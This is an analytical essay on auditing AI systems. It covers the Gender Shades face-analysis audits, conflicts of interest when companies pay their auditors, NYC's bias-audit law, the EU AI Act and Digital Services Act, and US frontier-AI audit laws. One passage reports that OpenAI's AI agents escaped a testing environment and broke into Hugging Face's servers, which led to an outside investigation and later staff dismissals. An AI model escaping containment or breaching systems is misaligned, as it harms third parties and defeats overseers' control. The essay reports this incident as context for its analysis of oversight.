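| Product | Named in first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
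| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

In August 2018, all five products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The three named companies had cut their error rates for this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while Amazon's product had an error rate of 31.4 per cent.

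This is some of the best evidence that an audit can precede a real improvement in a system, and the auditors had no contract, no inside access and no power over the companies. It is weaker evidence that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of progress is unknown, and the named companies may already have been working on the problem. Buolamwini also co-wrote both studies. A product that got better at guessing sex did not necessarily get better at telling people apart. A later US government study of 189 face recognition algorithms found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

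IBM's response shows why it matters who does the measuring. The company ran its own version of the test, counting only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99 per cent confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women. The rate in the re-test was 16.97 per cent. IBM's statistic is legitimate, but a customer who saw only that figure would have thought the software much more accurate than the re-test indicated.

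Auditors who work independently of the company they audit can face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements, and Clearview AI, a face recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed a journalist who said the law was probably the biggest barrier to such work, because an American anti-hacking statute might cover automatically collecting data from public websites.

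### When the auditee pays

A company that wants an outside audit usually hires an auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls this market "audits-as-a-service" and notes that it includes the Big Four accounting firms as well as specialists. This arrangement is a problem because the auditor is examining its own customer. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithm auditing firm ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not demand publication because clients "simply won't hire me".

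O'Neil's firm audited HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The firm reviewed the documentation for a single assessment but did not independently test HireVue's data or models. HireVue then required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Pymetrics, a competitor, was more open and let academics examine its code and publish their methods and findings. But it also funded the study, helped to frame the questions and had employees among the co-authors. Many researchers objected when it advertised the result as a "third-party audit".

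Both cases carry a risk of audit-washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit as evidence that a system is acceptable. A company can do this even without paying an auditor. Clearview, for example, boasted of perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a test method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it had obtained its photographs of faces.

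Other industries have had this problem for much longer. Raji, Xu and colleagues compare ten kinds of outside audit in the United States. In six of them, including audits of company accounts and organic farms, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor. In the other four, including nursing home inspections, a regulator does. Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the auditee selects the auditor, pays the bill, sets the scope and faces few consequences afterwards.

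Research on other kinds of audits suggests that commercial interests and familiarity can make auditors less rigorous. Car owners who can choose where to have their exhaust tested tend to move to lenient garages, and garages respond by becoming more lenient. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. Accountants who hope to sell a client other services tend to do worse audits. Enron, an energy company, paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

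The best evidence is for paying auditors from a common fund. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central pool instead of by the firm they were inspecting. Esther Duflo and the other economists who ran the trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and re-checked some of their readings, so the trial is better evidence for the three measures together than for any one of them. That is a good reason to adopt a common fund and assigned auditors together. An AI company that paid into a fund but still chose its auditor could keep choosing a lenient one.

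Somebody would have to run a scheme that assigns auditors to companies, though, and American regulators had little capacity to audit AI when Raji, Xu and colleagues wrote. An assigned auditor may also know less about the company. Rules that make auditors change clients every few years involve the same trade-off, because a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but needs time to understand the data. The evidence on those rules is mixed.

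Licensing looks less promising. It keeps people out of a profession, and there are already too few AI auditors. Several studies also found that stricter licensing of accountants made no meaningful difference to their work. Raji, Xu and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body, supervised by a public board that can discipline auditors. Their model is the board that Congress created after Enron's collapse, whose inspections drove some of the weaker accounting firms out of the market. But all six of the schemes in which the auditee chooses and pays the auditor have accreditation, so accreditation alone does not remove the conflict of interest.

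If people harmed by a system could sue an auditor who had negligently approved it, auditors would have less incentive to be lenient to keep a client. But this liability could also deter journalists and academics from auditing, since they already face legal threats and receive no fee to offset the risk. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that professional standards could define when an auditor has legal protection, and that auditors could lose their credentials for serious breaches such as selling an auditee's information to a competitor.

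### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even a reputable outside auditor depends on the company's employees for information, and a dispute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, concerns the terms on which employees can share it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

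According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not give specific reasons or connect the dismissals with METR.

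Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their mandates and describe internal policies for the investigation as "being developed in real time". Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other organisations, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first. Wang's case seems to be about something else, as she says OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email. She says she had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

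The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may legitimately protect confidential information, but its refusal to give details makes its account impossible to check. The three researchers also have their own reputations to defend. METR was able to publish its report, which counts against any suggestion that OpenAI suppressed the audit.

The researchers fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to restrict METR's access or end its work there. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitment. The researchers' most practical request is for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help whichever account is true, because employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less, and a company with clear rules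 could enforce them without seeming to punish cooperation.

### Standards, registers and a profession

If companies are going to keep hiring their own auditors, much depends on whether anybody checks the auditors' competence and honesty. In 2022 hardly anybody did. Only 7 per cent of the auditors who answered Costanza-Chock and colleagues used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. The researchers made six recommendations:

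- require independent audits against clearly defined standards;
- tell people when an algorithm is used to make decisions about them;
- make companies disclose the key findings of audits;
- collect reports of real harm and take them into account;
- involve the people most at risk;
- evaluate auditors and consider accrediting them.

Ninety-five per cent of respondents wanted the law to require audits, although some of them would gain business from it. Accreditation was unpopular, and 75 people ranked it last among possible regulations. One worry was that it would become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups, who have found some of the worst faults. Respondents split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit in detail. O'Neil feared that the definition would be too narrow, while Liz O'Sullivan, who ran another auditing firm, feared that a vague one would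 attract disingenuous businesses.

International standards bodies have since supplied part of what was missing. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside body can audit the organisation and certify that it meets these requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including competence in AI and rules for planning and carrying out audits.

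A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that a company has a working procedure for identifying and treating risks. Such a procedure would have been useful at the Dutch agency where nobody knew who owned the documentation, but the certificate does not establish that any particular model is fair or safe. ISO/IEC 42006 makes an incompetent certifier less likely, though the company seeking the certificate normally still chooses and pays the certifier.

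The British government has also tried to build a profession without licensing it. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance (a term that covers audits and other checks on AI systems), it planned to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that practitioners need and work out what information companies should give them. It also planned an £11 million fund for new methods. A code could give honest auditors something to cite when a client asks for a favour. But an auditor can ignore a voluntary code, and the roadmap left companies free to choose their auditors and to refuse them access.

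California went further on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 establishes a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The register could make it harder for a firm with no relevant skills to sell itself as an auditor. But neither a framework nor a register in itself requires a company to have an audit, whereas Illinois's law requires audits of major frontier developers. The laws' effect will also depend heavily on how California defines independence. A rule against owning shares in a client, for example, would not remove an auditor's incentive to please a client that might hire it again the next year.

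The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published the same month, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people" and could miss the most important sources of risk or the harms that affect people most. A competent auditor is not enough to avoid those failures, because somebody also has to decide which harms to look for. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that established audit firms, standards bodies and investors are already shaping those decisions. Most of the people at risk from a biased hiring tool or a faulty face recognition system have no role in these organisations.

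## Whether an audit can force a company to change

A company may carry on as before even if an auditor looks for the right harms, gets full access and reports honestly. The case for EBA therefore depends on a fourth premise, that findings have consequences. A law can require a company to have an audit, to publish the result, to fix what the auditor finds, and to stop using a system that fails, but it can also impose only some of these duties. For example, it could make the firm behind the hiring assistant pay for an audit every year without requiring it to publish a damning report or act on it.

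In 2022 Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argued that audits without clear standards invite audit-washing. Such an audit can be worse than none, because it distracts from harm and gives the company an excuse. It may also persuade more people than ordinary ethics-washing does, since an outsider appears to have checked the company's claims.

The best reply is that publishing an audit's results can itself push a company to change. The companies named in the *Gender Shades* audit improved their face analysis products although no law required them to. Published figures can also help regulators and people who want to sue. If that is right, a law might impose only the first two duties and rely on embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits for the rest. New York City has been trying this approach since 2023.

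### New York City's bias audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial software.

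The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the hiring assistant puts forward 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The selection rates are 30 and 50 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The law does not require figures on age or disability.

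Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by American federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring assistant would have to put forward 40 women to reach that ratio. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and the city's guidance confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has met this part of the law and can keep using the tool. Skipping the audit breaks the law even if the tool treats everyone equally. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and attach no consequence to that result.

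Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a case. Local Law 144 itself carries modest penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether their use meets these conditions. Two employers could therefore use the same hiring assistant, and one could avoid the audit by giving its ranking no more weight than the interview.

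### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied what a job seeker could learn from the law by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The researchers drew most of the employers from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, and added some large internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer between October 24 and November 9, 2023. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

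Despite these numbers, the other employers may not have broken the law. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit that it has not posted. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is lawful or a violation, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

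The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Most of the tools may have treated groups fairly equally, or employers with bad results may have withheld them. There is some evidence of withholding. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report that contained ratios below 0.8, although it may simply have stopped using the tool. An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. If a law requires companies to publish audit results but not to fix the problems found, hiding a problem can cost less than fixing it.

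Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours gathering every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. This is compatible with the earlier count, because a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53 per cent, however many ratios it reports. Some employers do therefore publish unflattering figures, which is a point in favour of disclosure.

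The figures are often unreliable, however. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half the men, which gives a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the true rate for women is 30 per cent (45 of 150) and the ratio falls to 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the worst case is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that these applicants had the same demographic make-up as the rest, the share was 28 per cent.

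Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when there is too little historical data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Such an audit cannot show whether the tool is biased, yet an employer can post it as a bias audit. Another auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool. This is very close to what Goodman and Trehu feared.

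### What the auditors saw

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but did not think it worked well. Several blamed the narrow definition of a covered tool, which software vendors and large employers had lobbied for.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the data and has no obligation to hand it over. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The same auditor said the sampling rules were so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national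 population is roughly even.

But the interviews also contain some of the better evidence that audits can change a company. One auditor said clients had begun to think about responsible AI and had, for the first time, compiled a single document describing their system. Another said that clients who had shared little data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. Some auditors sold further help with data management and staff training. These are auditors' accounts of their own clients, and Groves and colleagues did not measure whether hiring became fairer.

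One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it still used them elsewhere. The law changed this employer's behaviour, and Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is to make employers ask whether they need such tools. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because the employer presumably went back to human screening, and nobody has to publish an impact ratio for human recruiters.

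One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said a published audit could support a civil claim or action by a regulator. Another thought a harmed job seeker who complained to the city would find the burden of proof impossible to meet. Applicants may also not know that a tool was used.

### Two years with almost no enforcement

A law based on disclosure needs somebody to notice when companies disclose nothing. In New York City, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has this job. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144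 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one.

The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. This is the problem that null compliance creates for a regulator. Because the city relied on complaints, an employer that did not disclose its tool also made complaints less likely.

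According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells these bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. More active inspection would deal with employers that ignore the law, but the law would still not set a score that a tool must reach to pass its audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, does not set one either.

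Illinois regulates AI discrimination in employment more directly than New York City, whose audit law only requires employers to measure it. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on January 1, 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice of AI use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The two laws would work well together, because a ban is hard to enforce without measurements.

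### Stronger duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further on repair and withdrawal, but it often doesn't require an outside auditor. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and border control, the provider does the assessment itself. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, may do so only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need an outside organisation known as a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body.

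The maker of the hiring assistant could therefore approve its own product. If the company later had reason to think the product did not comply, it would have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the product, and national authorities could step in if it failed to do so. Fines for breaking the rules for high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, and the higher limit applies to large companies.

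As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, it is too early to know whether self-assessment leads companies to repair or withdraw systems.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits extend to the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and the fee may not depend on the result. These are sensible safeguards, although the company still chooses its auditor.

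If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes. The company then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out. It may refuse a recommendation, but it has to give reasons and describe what it will do instead. It must also publish the audit and its response, though it can remove confidential material.

| Law | Have an outside audit | Publish the result | Fix what is found | Stop using a failing system |
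|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | A summary | No | No, but the tool needs an audit less than a year old |
| EU AI Act, hiring software | No, the provider assesses itself | A declaration of conformity, without the test results | Yes | Yes, if the provider cannot make it comply |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, every year | Yes, with redactions | Yes, or give reasons and alternatives | Not because of the audit alone |

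The duty to comply or explain seems the most promising of these arrangements because it stops a company from quietly ignoring a finding but does not force it to follow bad advice. Publication also matters because, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) observes, auditors and researchers find it harder to develop common standards when reports stay private.

It is less clear that the audits have led to enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, for breaches involving misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But the Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, and the platforms did not publish their first audit reports until late 2024. The case shows that a regulator with its own powers can punish a platform without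 needing an audit to start the process.

### American laws for frontier AI

In the United States, states have moved first. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also sets rules for auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and update it every year. They must also release a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, so it is not a neutral judge of the law's merits.

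SB 315 clearly requires a company to have an audit and publish the results. It also has the company write much of the standard it is audited against, as when a company chooses its own ethical principles. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor can establish that the developer ran the tests. But if the framework allows the release of a model that did badly, the developer can release that model and still comply. An audit against such a framework is useful mainly if the law or a regulator sets minimum requirements for the framework.

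California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require an annual independent audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to assess models.

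There is a reasonable case for starting with required transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed list of tests could go out of date within months. But New York City's experience suggests that transparency rules need a clear definition of who must disclose, and a regulator that looks for those who don't. This is easier for frontier AI, which has only a few large, well-known developers.

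On September 15, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill then before Congress that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had endorsed a federal audit mandate. Its support makes some kind of mandate more likely, but a company can support mandatory audits and still oppose having to withdraw a model that fails one.

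### The room left for ethics

None of these laws requires an ethics-based audit as Mökander and colleagues define it. New York City requires impact ratios, the EU checks companies against its own legislation, and Illinois's law addresses catastrophic risk. Ethical principles do influence the laws. For instance, the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, and an impact ratio expresses one idea of fairness. But before an audit begins, legislators or the company have decided which principles count and how to measure them.

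That still leaves much for EBA to examine. Suppose the hiring assistant has an impact ratio of 0.85 for women, and the employer has published it. The employer has met its audit duties in New York City and is above the federal rule of thumb. An ethics-based auditor could still ask whether the employer should close the remaining gap, whether the tool is fair to disabled or older applicants, and whether rejected candidates deserve an explanation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* notes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI, so laws will probably keep leaving such questions open. But if the employer decides that acting on the answers is too expensive, it faces no legal penalty for ignoring audit findings that go beyond the law.
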